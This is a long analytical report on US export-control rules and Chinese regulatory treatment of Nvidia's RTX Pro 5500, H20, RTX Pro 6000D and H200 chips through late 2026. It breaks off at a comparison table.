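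Smaller jobs avoid most of these problems. A model with a few billion parameters needs fewer cards and moves less data, which fits reports that Chinese companies have pre-trained small models on linked RTX Pro 5500s. The card should also be good at fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a particular task. Some methods leave the original weights unchanged and train only a small set of additional ones, so a single card can adapt a 70-billion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per weight.

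## Do US export rules allow the card to be sold to China?

Nvidia can probably sell the RTX Pro 5500 to China without an export licence, but this depends on how fast the card does AI arithmetic, which press summaries of its specifications omit. The card must stay below a published limit on computing power, which is looser for chips not meant for data centres. It must also meet limits on memory and link speed that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave to companies privately in 2025.

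### How BIS measures computing power

BIS controls AI chips mainly through an entry on its list called 3A090. It gave the entry roughly its present form in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which replaced a more complicated test from the year before. The text in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) defines total processing performance, or TPP, as:

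TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate operations a chip can do per second, in trillions. Chipmakers count each multiplication and the addition that follows as two operations, so the formula doubles MacTOPS. In practice, TPP is a chip's dense speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. A chip that does 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one that does 300 trillion 16-bit operations. If a chip's number formats give different TPPs, the highest counts. BIS assumes a chip's speed is the highest its manufacturer claims in its own literature.

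The RTX 5090 has a TPP of about 6,700. If the RTX Pro 5500 does 1,600 to 1,800 trillion dense 4-bit operations per second, its TPP is 6,400 to 7,200. If Nvidia has slowed the card's AI arithmetic as much as it did on the RTX 5090 D, its TPP is about 4,750.

The second measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. It stops manufacturers from getting around the TPP limit with smaller chips that buyers could combine. The GB202 chip in the RTX Pro 5500 measures 762 square millimetres, according to HMC Tech's *NVIDIA RTX PRO 5000 Blackwell Specs*. The calculation uses the whole chip's area, including the blocks Nvidia has switched off, which gives a density of about 6.2 for the slowed version and 8.4 to 9.4 for the faster one.

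A chip for data centres falls under 3A090 if it meets any of these conditions:

- TPP of 4,800 or more
- TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of at least 3.2
- TPP of at least 2,400 but less than 4,800, and a density of at least 1.6

The entry exempts a chip that is not "designed or marketed for use in datacenters" if its TPP is below 4,800, whatever its density.

### Why the workstation label matters

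The table applies these tests to both estimates of the card's speed.

| | Slowed card, TPP about 4,750 | Full-speed card, TPP 6,400–7,200 |
|---|---|---|
| Not designed or marketed for data centres | Outside 3A090 | Under 3A090, but a licence exception may apply |
| Designed or marketed for data centres | Under 3A090 because of its density | Under 3A090 because of both TPP and density |

The RTX Pro 5500 falls outside the entry only if it is both slow enough and a genuine workstation product. A GB202 chip sold for data centres would need a TPP below 2,400, just over a third of the RTX 5090's, to fall outside it. The exemption also covers the finished card, because the entries for boards and computers depend on how BIS treats the chip inside.

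To use Notified Advanced Computing, the licence exception for faster workstation and gaming chips, an exporter has to notify BIS before shipping to China, and BIS can refuse. Nvidia sold the slower RTX 5090 D in China rather than rely on this exception for its gaming business there, which suggests that it treats a total processing performance of 4,800 as the practical ceiling.

If so, the RTX Pro 5500s bound for China are probably slowed too. Tom's Hardware expects the card to perform about as well as the RTX 5090, but a slowed card would fall short of that, at least in AI arithmetic. It would take longer to process long prompts but would generate text about as fast.

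Nvidia reportedly describes the card as designed for rack-mounted workstations, which makes its status less clear. Such a workstation sits in a machine room, and an engineer uses it from a desk elsewhere. It physically resembles a server, and 3A090 does not define "datacenter".

Nvidia could cite the card's name, its place in the workstation range and its use for graphics and simulation. A sceptical official could cite its liquid-cooled version, its ability to be divided among several users, and cloud companies' orders for hundreds of thousands of cards.

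The test is what Nvidia designs and markets the card for, so ByteDance would not change the card's export status just by installing it in a data centre. But if Nvidia's sales staff promoted the card to cloud companies for serving AI models at scale, BIS might reasonably call that marketing for data centres. The card would then need a licence at any plausible speed.

### The private limits on memory and links

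The H20, an AI chip that Nvidia built for China, was within the published limits on computing power but had very fast memory. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the chip in China. The requirement also covered any chip with equivalent memory bandwidth or link performance, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA Expected to Launch RTX PRO 6000 Special Edition* (2025).

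"Equivalent" is a loose description. The H20 has a memory bandwidth of about 4,000 GB/s, nearly three times that of the RTX Pro 5500, but companies reported much lower limits. Intel told Chinese customers that month that its chips would need a licence if they reached any of three limits, according to press reports. The table compares the RTX Pro 5500 with those limits.

| | Reported limit | RTX Pro 5500 |
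|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth | 1,400 GB/s | 1,398 GB/s |
| Links to other chips and the computer | 1,100 GB/s | 128 GB/s |
| Both combined | 1,700 GB/s | 1,526 GB/s |

BIS sent the limits in letters to individual companies instead of publishing a regulation, so the 1,400 GB/s figure rests on second-hand accounts, but the specifications of Nvidia's products support it. Heise's *Cat and mouse*, a German report from 2025, described the RTX Pro 6000D as Nvidia's answer to the new limits on memory and link speed. Reuters reported that year that the 6000D had a memory bandwidth of 1,398 GB/s, just under the American threshold. The RTX Pro 5500 has the same bandwidth and, as Tom's Hardware noted, the same unusual 84 GB of memory. Nvidia seems to have reused a memory design first made for China.

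The RTX 5090 D, a gaming card, also fits the pattern. According to Peddie in *Second best not good enough, says China*, Nvidia made a second version with 24 GB of memory instead of 32 GB to comply with US controls. Removing a quarter of the memory modules cuts the card's bandwidth from 1,792 GB/s to 1,344 GB/s. This suggests that the private limits apply to gaming and workstation cards, so the label that helps the RTX Pro 5500 under 3A090 would not help it under those limits.

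Using GDDR7 instead of the faster HBM does not exempt the card from the memory test if BIS counts bandwidth as it does in its January 2026 licensing rule. The rule's definition includes all the memory a chip reads directly and gives graphics memory as an example (Federal Register, 2026).

### What if the card did need a licence?

The January 2026 rule lets BIS consider licences for China case by case if a chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The RTX Pro 5500 is far below both limits, but Nvidia would have trouble meeting the other conditions.

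One obstacle is that the card may be too new to qualify. According to the rule's summary, the policy covers chips that were commercially available in the United States when BIS published the rule on 15 January 2026. Nvidia launched the RTX Pro 5500 eight months later. The detailed list of what exporters must certify omits this condition, so Nvidia's lawyers could argue that it is not binding.

The cap on volume, which is half of what Nvidia has shipped to American customers, would be harder to get around. To fill October's orders for more than three million cards under a licence, Nvidia would first have to ship more than six million in the United States. The card appeals to Chinese buyers largely because it seems to fall outside these licensing rules.

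Even if the card itself did not require a licence, Nvidia would still need one to sell it to sanctioned companies or military users in China. BIS also controls chips that an exporter knows will go into a Chinese supercomputer. It defines a supercomputer as a system with at least 200 petaflops (200,000 trillion operations per second) of 32-bit computing power in 41,600 cubic feet or less, which is enough room for about 400 server racks.

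If the RTX Pro 5500 matches the RTX 5090's 105 trillion 32-bit operations per second, about 1,900 cards would reach that level. A company could argue that servers answering separate users' requests do not form a single system. That argument would be weaker if the company linked thousands of cards to train one model. Chinese companies have reportedly begun to test this on a smaller scale.

### How good is the evidence that the card is legal?

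In September 2026, industry executives expected the card to fall outside US export restrictions, but the US government had not commented on it. By October, Reuters was describing the card as export-compliant, as was *China’s tech giants drop $35 billion on export-compliant Nvidia RTX Pro 5500* in Tom's Hardware, though press reports do not settle whether the card can legally be exported.

Any BIS ruling on the card's classification may never become public. American exporters usually classify their own products, and a company that is unsure can ask BIS. BIS said in its 2023 rule that the law generally requires it to keep such business information confidential. BIS might have privately approved Nvidia's classification, or Nvidia might not have asked.

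Nvidia's behaviour is better evidence than the press descriptions. It has given Chinese customers a delivery schedule, which it would be unlikely to do if it thought the card needed a licence, because it has lost Chinese sales to sudden rule changes before. The card's memory bandwidth also exactly matches the 6000D's, which suggests the same. Neither fact shows how BIS would interpret "designed or marketed for use in datacenters" if it examined the card closely.

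BIS could also change the rules before the main deliveries begin. The H20 was legal to sell until the government wrote to Nvidia in April 2025, and another letter could stop sales of the RTX Pro 5500 just as quickly. Tansun Technology warned investors about this risk when it disclosed its order.

### Nvidia's complaint about old gaming products

Nvidia's spokesperson did not name the nearly five-year-old gaming products that US controls supposedly still cover, but the best candidate is the RTX 4090, which went on sale in October 2022. Its TPP is about 5,300, just over the 4,800 limit. The previous top gaming card, the RTX 3090 Ti, has a TPP of about 2,600 and would be exempt.

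Nvidia has a point that the controls become outdated, because BIS has kept the 4,800 limit since 2023 while each new generation of gaming cards has become faster. Every few years, the limit therefore covers more of Nvidia's lower-end cards. The January 2026 policy makes this look stranger, since BIS will now consider licences for the H200, which has a TPP of about 15,800, while an old gaming card with a third of that TPP is still on the control list.

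But a fixed limit makes sense if the aim is to restrict how much computing power China can buy. A chip does as many calculations per second in 2026 as it did in 2022, and a four-year-old card can still run AI models. Nvidia's argument is stronger if Chinese companies can easily buy something equally good at home.

### What the November 2026 rule changes

BIS's interim rule on remote access, which took effect on 19 November 2026, deals with Chinese companies that rent restricted chips in other countries. It probably does not apply to the RTX Pro 5500.

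The rule requires a licence to send controlled AI chips anywhere in the world if the exporter knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a note by the law firm Morrison Foerster. "Significant" means a combined TPP of more than 12 million, or about 760 H200s. Data centres that work together count as one towards this limit.

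The requirement also applies if an operator starts serving Chinese customers after receiving the chips. Data centres that already provide this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence, or they could "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster called some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements "contestable".

The same rule adds licence requirements for controlled chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying American companies. BIS cited the risk that chips sent to these countries would end up elsewhere.

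All this applies to chips under 3A090 and the entries that depend on it. If the RTX Pro 5500 is exempt from 3A090, ByteDance could install it in Malaysia, or rent it from a Malaysian operator, without a licence under the new rule. If it is not exempt, an overseas data centre could provide Chinese companies with at most about 2,500 of the cards under the limit, and fewer if the cards run at full speed.

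The rule may increase Chinese demand for the card because it makes H200s and newer accelerators harder to rent abroad but apparently leaves this weaker card unrestricted.

### Did the Nvidia scandal cause the rule?

The rule appeared during a controversy over how Nvidia chips had reached China. Political Wire's *U.S. Moves to Limit Remote Access to Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quoted a Bloomberg report that linked the rule to growing scrutiny after "an alleged espionage scandal involving Nvidia Corp". The Information reported that Jensen Huang's long-standing ties to a woman named Alice Huang had enabled more than $7 billion of Nvidia chip sales to China. These allegations come from press reports rather than court findings.

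The controversy probably affected the timing more than the content. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* described a long-expected measure and suggested that it could help the department answer its critics. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not mention Nvidia in its announcement. It attributed the rule to advances in cloud computing, but also said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. BIS normally writes its own rules, so the White House may have wanted more control over the issue.

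*Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) reports that Nvidia responded by warning customers that they could be sued for serving Chinese clients.

### Could Congress restrict the card?

Morales also mentioned a pending Senate bill. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend BIS's authority over chip shipments to cover use of the chips over a network. The act would give the November rule a stronger legal basis, but would not by itself lower the performance limits that the RTX Pro 5500 seems to meet.

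A law aimed at the card would have to change one of those limits. Congress could remove the exemption for chips not meant for data centres, which would bring the RTX Pro 5500 under the controls because of its performance density, but this would also affect many gaming cards. A lower limit on memory bandwidth would be more selective. A limit of 1,300 GB/s, for example, would cover the RTX Pro 5500 but not the RTX 4090, whose bandwidth is about 1,000 GB/s. BIS could make either change without Congress, and it is accepting public comments on the November rule until 19 January 2027.

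## How did Beijing treat Nvidia's earlier chips for China?

In the second half of 2025, Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20 and then told them to cancel orders for the RTX Pro 6000D, both of which Nvidia had designed for China. The RTX Pro 6000D has as much memory as the RTX Pro 5500 and reads it at the same speed, so the hardware alone can't explain why a ministry favoured the newer card a year later.

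The table lists the measures in order. Only the first was public, and unnamed people described the rest to reporters.

| Date in 2025 | Who acted | Measure | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 July | CAC | Summoned Nvidia to explain security risks in the H20 | Users' data and network security |
| July and August | CAC, NDRC and other regulators | Questioned companies about the H20 and discouraged or paused orders | Security, and the availability of Chinese chips |
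| Mid-September | CAC | Told companies to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D and cancel orders | None reported at the time |
| September and October | Customs, with the CAC | Checked chip shipments at major ports | Enforcing the regulators' guidance |
| By early November | Unidentified | Told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips | None reported |

### Washington blocks the H20, then relents

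The H20's fast memory makes it good at inference, and Biden administration officials once considered restricting the chip. By one of their estimates, running advanced models without it would cost Chinese companies three to six times as much, according to a Bloomberg article that Advisor Perspectives (2025) republished.

The US government imposed a licence requirement on the H20 on 9 April 2025. Five days later it told Nvidia the requirement would last indefinitely, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. NVIDIA (2025) reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion for the quarter that ended that month and a $4.5 billion charge for excess stock and purchase commitments.

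In July Jensen Huang announced that Washington would let sales resume. He also announced a new RTX Pro card for China, the 6000D, which according to TechNode was aimed at smart factories and logistics.

As an unusual condition of the H20's return, Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 percent of its H20 revenue from China. Fortune (2025) reported that in late August Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the government had not yet published a regulation requiring this. Nvidia had received some licences by then but was still sorting out the arrangement, and Chinese authorities were objecting to the chip before shipments had resumed.

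American officials described the reversal as part of a bargain over Chinese rare-earth magnets. Beijing publicly denied this, and its treatment of the H20 over the following weeks makes the denial more believable.

### What did Chinese authorities tell H20 buyers?

The CAC's summons of 31 July was directed at Nvidia, not its customers. The regulator cited China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information when it asked the company to explain the H20's security risks and submit evidence, according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025). Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* noted that Chinese law does not usually treat a summons as a penalty.

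Chinese officials feared that the chips could report their location or that someone could shut them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had such "backdoors". The fear had some basis, because members of the U.S. Congress had introduced a bill to catch smugglers by requiring location verification in advanced AI chips.

Regulators also wrote to buyers privately. In some letters, they asked companies why they were buying H20s instead of Chinese chips and whether they had found security problems. They most strongly discouraged using H20s for government or national security work, whether by state enterprises or private firms. Bloomberg's sources said the letters did not amount to a ban.

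Other accounts describe something closer to an order. Trivium China's *Beijing pressures firms over Nvidia’s H20 chip* (2025) reported that the CAC had told more than a dozen technology companies at a meeting to halt H20 purchases. Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips*, citing the Financial Times, reported that the CAC had told large companies to stop placing new orders until the government finished a national security review. The NDRC reportedly issued its own informal notice. But *Chinese firms still want Nvidia chips despite government pressure not to buy* (2025), an early September Reuters story carried by BNN Bloomberg, reported that authorities had not ordered companies to stop buying Nvidia products.

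These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A company that had paused new orders during a review could truthfully say that nobody had banned it from buying Nvidia chips. Regulators may also have been firmer in a meeting than in their letters, or firmer with some companies than with others. The best-supported version is that the CAC asked at least some large buyers to pause purchases, while others received questions and discouragement.

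The Financial Times also reported that Chinese officials looked for ways to curb H20 purchases because they felt insulted by Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. He had said that America should sell China enough chips for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". The remark may have affected the timing of the pressure, but officials had urged companies to choose Chinese chips over the H20 as early as September 2024.

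Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, thought the regulatory uncertainty was useful to Beijing because it gave Huawei a captive market for everything it could make, while companies could still buy H20s to meet the rest of their needs.

If that was the plan, few of those purchases took place. The H20 brought in only about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October 2025, according to TrendForce. At the reported price of $10,000 to $12,000, that is roughly 4,000 to 5,000 chips. Reuters had reported in July that Nvidia had 600,000 to 700,000 in stock.

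Beijing was only partly responsible for this collapse. The revenue-sharing arrangement was still delaying shipments in mid-September, about halfway through the quarter. Kress said large orders had never come in and blamed geopolitical tensions and growing competition.

### The order to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D

Nvidia began shipping the 6000D in the week of 15 September 2025. That same week, the CAC told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing the card and cancel their orders. The Financial Times reported the instruction, citing three people, and Bloomberg then reported it from its own sources. The evidence for this instruction is stronger than the evidence for the September 2026 approval signal.

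Companies had already begun testing and verifying the card with Nvidia's server suppliers. After the instruction, they told those suppliers to stop all work on it, according to Engadget's *China reportedly bans tech companies from buying NVIDIA's AI chips*.

Reports differ on how much the instruction covered. The Financial Times first wrote that the CAC had told companies to stop buying "all" of Nvidia's AI chips, then removed the word "all", according to a correction in Bloomberg's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025). But three weeks later, the Financial Times' *China launches customs crackdown on Nvidia AI chips* again described an order to stop testing and buying all Nvidia products.

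The narrower version is more likely, because the newspaper corrected its first story and Bloomberg's sources mentioned only the 6000D. An instruction about that one model would not affect the RTX Pro 5500, which Nvidia launched a year later, but one covering every Nvidia product would presumably still apply until the CAC withdrew it.

The CAC gave no public explanation. The Financial Times later reported that senior officials had concluded that Chinese chips now performed about as well as the ones Nvidia made for China, but three people in engineering operations at Chinese technology companies told Reuters that Nvidia's chips were better. The officials had a stronger case against the 6000D than against the H20, because the 6000D has only about a third of the H20's memory bandwidth.

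Trade tensions may also have played a part. That Monday, while American and Chinese delegations were meeting in Madrid, Chinese authorities accused Nvidia of breaking antitrust law by violating the conditions of its 2020 purchase of Mellanox, a networking company. Gordon (2025), in *Nvidia shares drop, China tech surges*, pointed out that China has used antitrust investigations to show displeasure with American trade policy. But the instruction to Chinese companies was private, so it seems unlikely that the CAC meant it as a message to Washington unless it expected a leak.

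Huang said he was "disappointed with what I see" but that the two countries had "larger agendas to work out".

### Checks at the ports

Until the autumn of 2025, Chinese customs officers did little to stop chip imports if the importer paid the duty. The customs authority then sent teams to major ports to inspect semiconductor shipments, in coordination with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The Financial Times reported the inspections on 10 October, citing three people, and said they had begun in the previous few weeks.

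The inspections were meant to make sure that companies followed the regulators' guidance, and they first targeted the H20 and the 6000D. A company that had ignored a private warning from the CAC could now lose its shipment at the border.

One person said officers had since extended the checks to all advanced chips, partly to catch smuggled ones that American rules barred from China. The newspaper had estimated that smugglers brought in at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's best chips in three months that year. Some customs officials also checked past imports for false declarations.

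China's customs authority did not comment. It is unclear how many shipments the officers stopped. The H20's poor sales don't indicate the number, because few companies were trying to import the chip by then.

### Foreign chips in state-funded data centres

In August 2025, one person with direct knowledge of the deliberations told Bloomberg that Beijing might extend its strictest guidance beyond sensitive government work. By early November it had done so, ordering new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips.

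Reuters reported that the order required owners of data centres less than 30 percent complete to remove any foreign chips already installed or cancel plans to buy them. Officials would decide case by case on projects further along. One private company in a north-western province put a planned data centre with Nvidia chips on hold before breaking ground.

The guidance kept some data centres from using the H20, H200 and B200. The United States did not allow Nvidia to sell the H200 or B200 to China at the time, but Chinese buyers could still get them on the grey market.

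The order could affect a large part of the market, since most Chinese data centres had received some state funding. AI data centre projects had attracted more than $100 billion in state funding since 2021, according to Reuters' count of government tenders. But nobody outside the government knew how many projects were far enough along to escape the rule.

Reuters' sources did not mention workstation cards, but a ban on foreign AI chips would make little sense if it exempted a card that companies bought to run AI models. If the guidance still applies, even a company with MIIT's approval might have to keep its RTX Pro 5500s out of new data centres that have received public money.

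### Did Chinese companies want the 6000D?

Before the CAC intervened, several companies had said they would order tens of thousands of 6000Ds, according to the Financial Times. But in October 2026 Reuters' sources said, as Stan relayed, that Chinese companies had shown little interest in the card because they hoped Washington would allow sales of more powerful chips.

Both accounts can be true, because tens of thousands of cards was a small number in this market. JPMorgan had expected Nvidia to produce about 1.5 million 6000Ds in the second half of 2025, and Morgan Stanley had predicted 2 million. Even if five companies had each bought 50,000, their combined purchases would have been only a sixth of JPMorgan's forecast.

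The companies had also mostly indicated plans to buy rather than made firm purchases, although some must have placed orders for the CAC to have them cancelled. It makes sense for a large company to test a card it has doubts about. Other companies had already decided against it, according to Reuters' report of 16 September 2025, published by CP24 as *Nvidia’s new RTX6000D chip for China finds little favor with major firms* (2025).

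That report appeared the day before news of the CAC's instruction, so companies did not simply make up their lack of interest afterwards to save face. But the CAC might already have spoken to some of them that week, and weeks of pressure over the H20 had probably made them more cautious about ordering anything from Nvidia.

The reasons that sources gave in 2025 and 2026 are also consistent. In 2025, sources complained that the 6000D was expensive for what it did. It cost about 50,000 yuan ($7,000), and samples performed worse than the RTX 5090, which grey-market sellers offered for less than half as much. Companies were also hoping for the B30A, a chip that Nvidia wanted permission to sell in China. They expected it to be up to six times as powerful as the H20 for about twice the price, which would have made the 6000D poor value by comparison.

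The CAC's order therefore did fairly little harm to Chinese companies. It cancelled modest purchases of a card that many of them didn't want, while they waited for something better.

### How different are the 6000D and the 5500?

By the measures that matter most for inference, the cards are nearly identical.

| | RTX Pro 6000D | RTX Pro 5500 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip generation | Blackwell | Blackwell |
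| Memory | 84 GB | 84 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,398 GB/s | 1,398 GB/s |
| Reported price in China | About $7,000 | About $11,400 |
| Reported demand | Tens of thousands of cards from several companies | More than three million from three companies |
| Reported official response | CAC told companies to stop testing and cancel orders | MIIT told some companies that it intended to approve purchases |

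Both cards read their memory at the same speed, so they have the same maximum speed when generating text for a single user. They can also hold the same number of conversations in memory at once.

The 5500 may compute faster than the 6000D. Samples of the 6000D were slower than the RTX 5090, which uses the same processor as the 5500. But the gap could be small if Nvidia has slowed the 5500's AI calculations.

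The 5500's extra speed would not obviously make Chinese officials more willing to allow it. If they wanted to protect Huawei from competition, a faster Nvidia card would be a bigger threat. They might instead have blocked only chips that Chinese companies could match, as the Financial Times' account of 2025 implies. By that standard, the 5500 should have faced at least as much resistance as the 6000D, because Huawei has since announced the Ascend 950PR, which on paper beats both Nvidia cards on memory and bandwidth.

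A regulator worried about hidden tracking or remote shutdown would also have as much reason to distrust one card as the other, because both come from the same American company and the same chip generation.

The more important differences are outside the hardware. By October 2026 Chinese companies had largely given up hope of better Nvidia chips and were short of computing power, so they were willing to pay about 60 percent more for a card with the same memory and bandwidth. The favourable signal also came from MIIT, whereas the CAC had issued the order against the 6000D. The CAC may have changed its mind since, or it may not have given its view on the 5500.

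## How does the signal compare with the H200 approvals?

Chinese officials went further with the H200 in January 2026 than with the RTX Pro 5500 in September, reportedly approving purchases of more than 400,000 H200s by three named companies. But the first chips took more than six months to arrive, and by November probably only a few tens of thousands had entered mainland China with official permission.

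### Washington's terms and its 25 percent

The United States barred H200 exports to China until December 2025, when President Trump announced that he would let Nvidia sell the chip to approved Chinese customers. He had met Xi Jinping at a summit that autumn. Jensen Huang had lobbied for months before BIS eased its licensing policy in January 2026, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne.

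Trump also wanted the government to take a share of the sales, which was 15 percent for the H20 in 2025 and rose to 25 percent for the H200. The payment is legally an import tax. According to HotHardware's *China Shifts Stance On NVIDIA H200 Chip Imports During CEO's Visit*, the government collects it through the January tariff on chips that pass through the United States on their way to China.

The distinction matters because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Gregory Meeks, a Democratic congressman, argued in December 2026 that the fee still breaks constitutional limits (Shilov, 2026, *Congressman accuses Nvidia, Trump of violating constitutional restrictions on GPU export fees*). If he won that argument, the fee would end but the licence requirement would remain.

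The tariff sums are modest so far. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, so the tariff on them was probably no more than about $600 million.

The tariff does not seem to have put buyers off, and weak demand clearly did not keep licensed H200s out of mainland China. By the end of October, sellers there were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). That is roughly $110,000 per chip, including its share of the server, against about $27,000 for a chip bought through official channels.

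### A ban and an approval in the same month

In January 2026 Chinese customs officers told agents that H200s could not enter the country. HotHardware called this a de facto ban and left open whether Beijing wanted leverage over Washington or was protecting Chinese chipmakers.

Beijing had changed its position by 28 January. Officials approved the first purchases while Huang was visiting China, according to TRT World. Two of Reuters' three sources said the approval covered more than 400,000 chips for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, and that other companies were queueing for later rounds. HotHardware estimated that the chips would cost $30,000 to $40,000 each, or $12 billion to $16 billion in total.

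The approval came with conditions, which one person said were so restrictive that customers were not placing orders. Chinese companies had already asked Nvidia for more than two million H200s. Both accounts could be true if the companies reserved chips early and then declined to commit once they saw Beijing's terms.

Nvidia would have run short in January if Beijing had approved everything, because it had far fewer than two million H200s in stock. Beijing approved a smaller number, and its conditions blocked shipments before supply could become a problem. By August Nvidia held an estimated 500,000 H200s made mainly for China, according to the Financial Times figures in TechRepublic's *ByteDance, Tencent Receive 20,000 Nvidia H200 Shipments Under Relaxed Beijing Rules* (2026). That stock would have covered the whole January approval.

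### Did the May summit help?

In May 2026, Reuters reported that Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200. TrendForce put the limit at 75,000 chips per company, but in August both TechRepublic and *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) put it at 100,000. The limit may have risen, or it may differ between companies. At the lower limit, ten companies could have bought 750,000 chips in total, nearly twice the number Beijing had reportedly approved in January.

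Nvidia had not delivered any H200s to the ten companies when Trump and Xi met again that month, and the meeting did not lead to large shipments soon afterwards. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, a senior official at the US Commerce Department, told Congress on 14 July that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong. This is among the best evidence about the H200 approvals because Kessler spoke on the record and his department issues the licences.

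Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that American licences by then covered more buyers, but deliveries were still negligible. Li attributed the low deliveries to scrutiny in both Washington and Beijing.

Until Washington issued individual licences, Nvidia could not have delivered the chips even to a company that accepted all of Beijing's conditions. After May, the companies had American permission and Nvidia had chips to sell, but the companies still lacked usable permission from Beijing.

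The Information reported in July that Chinese officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others they could receive permission to buy limited numbers of H200s. Alibaba and ByteDance had supposedly had permission since January, so either that approval had lapsed or it had never let them import anything.

The terms were also tighter. Officials said the chips were for training AI models and that companies should prioritize Chinese processors for inference. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips, less than half the January figure, spread over more companies.

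### The first deliveries

ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s in August, the Financial Times reported. *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), a Reuters article in Deccan Chronicle, gave the same figures and added that a few other companies could soon receive similar shipments. The two companies' combined 20,000 chips were about 5 percent of the number Beijing had approved in January.

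Each server order needed its own approval from the NDRC. Lenovo and other manufacturers began offering H200 servers to Chinese customers again, but in small numbers.

By November, several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 of the chips, according to one of Reuters' sources. The repeated figure suggests that officials set a standard allowance for large companies instead of judging how many chips each one needed. Three sources also said small quantities had arrived through intermediaries and indirect routes.

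### Why most of the chips had to stay in Hong Kong

Washington had licensed H200 sales to the companies, but Beijing told them to keep most of the chips in Hong Kong. The territory is part of China but outside the mainland's customs border, so chips can arrive there without the import approval the mainland requires. Engineers in Beijing or Shenzhen can then use them over a network.

Reports differ on whether the first deliveries had to stay outside the mainland. The Next Web wrote in August that ByteDance and Tencent had to keep even their first shipments in Hong Kong. The better-supported version is that each company could bring only about 10,000 chips into the mainland. James and TechRepublic both describe the limit as covering most of each company's allowance, and Reuters' sources said in November that China had let some chips in.

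A company cannot easily use tens of thousands of H200s in Hong Kong because the city lacks the electricity to run them, as Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* pointed out. Hong Kong's data centres have a total capacity of about 581 megawatts. A server with eight H200s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so a company with 90,000 chips would need more than 110 megawatts before cooling, nearly a fifth of the city's total. One person told the Financial Times that companies badly wanted the chips but had trouble using them there.

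As a result, about 600,000 H200s were in storage there by early November, two people told Reuters. Running them would take about 750 megawatts, more than all the city's data centres combined can supply.

It is unclear who owned the chips waiting at the border. At $27,000 each, they would be worth about $16 billion, nearly seven times what Nvidia reported in licensed sales to China for the quarter. Few can have been sold earlier, since Kessler said in July that hardly any had even reached Hong Kong. The most likely explanation is that most still belonged to Nvidia or its suppliers, including the 500,000 that Nvidia reportedly held in August. If so, Chinese companies had not yet bought most of them.

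### Nvidia stops shipping

On 17 November 2026 Colette Kress, who became Nvidia's interim chief executive after Huang resigned the week before, told analysts that the company was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper data-centre products to China. Hopper is the chip generation that includes the H200. Nvidia's sales forecast included no such sales. Kress did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent.

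Nvidia had already earned $2.4 billion from these licensed sales to China, about 2 percent of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue it reported for the same quarter.

The simplest explanation for the halt is that Beijing was not letting many chips in and Hong Kong had no room for more. American politics may also have contributed. Huang resigned, and Nvidia's sales to China were attracting more scrutiny in Washington. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), a Bloomberg article, quoted Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, as saying that "national security dynamics" were greatly changing the company's market.

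The Trump administration had also just announced its rule on remote access to advanced chips (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026). But that rule mainly covers Chinese companies that use chips in other countries, and no one has shown that it caused the halt.

Kress's statement does not cover the RTX Pro 5500, which belongs to the newer Blackwell generation and apparently needs no licence.

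### How many H200s had arrived by December?

No official total exists. If "several" companies means between three and six, they had brought 30,000 to 60,000 H200s into the mainland by early November. Chips that came through intermediaries would add to this, but nobody has published a number for them.

As a rough check, the $2.4 billion in Nvidia revenue would pay for about 60,000 to 90,000 H200s at $27,000 to $40,000 per chip, or fewer if the total includes other Hopper products. Some of those chips may have stayed in Hong Kong. The two estimates are reasonably consistent, and both are far below the 400,000 that Beijing approved in January.

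The total probably did not grow much in the following month. Nvidia had stopped shipping, and there were no reports by early December that Beijing had released the chips in Hong Kong.

### The two cases side by side

| | H200 | RTX Pro 5500 |
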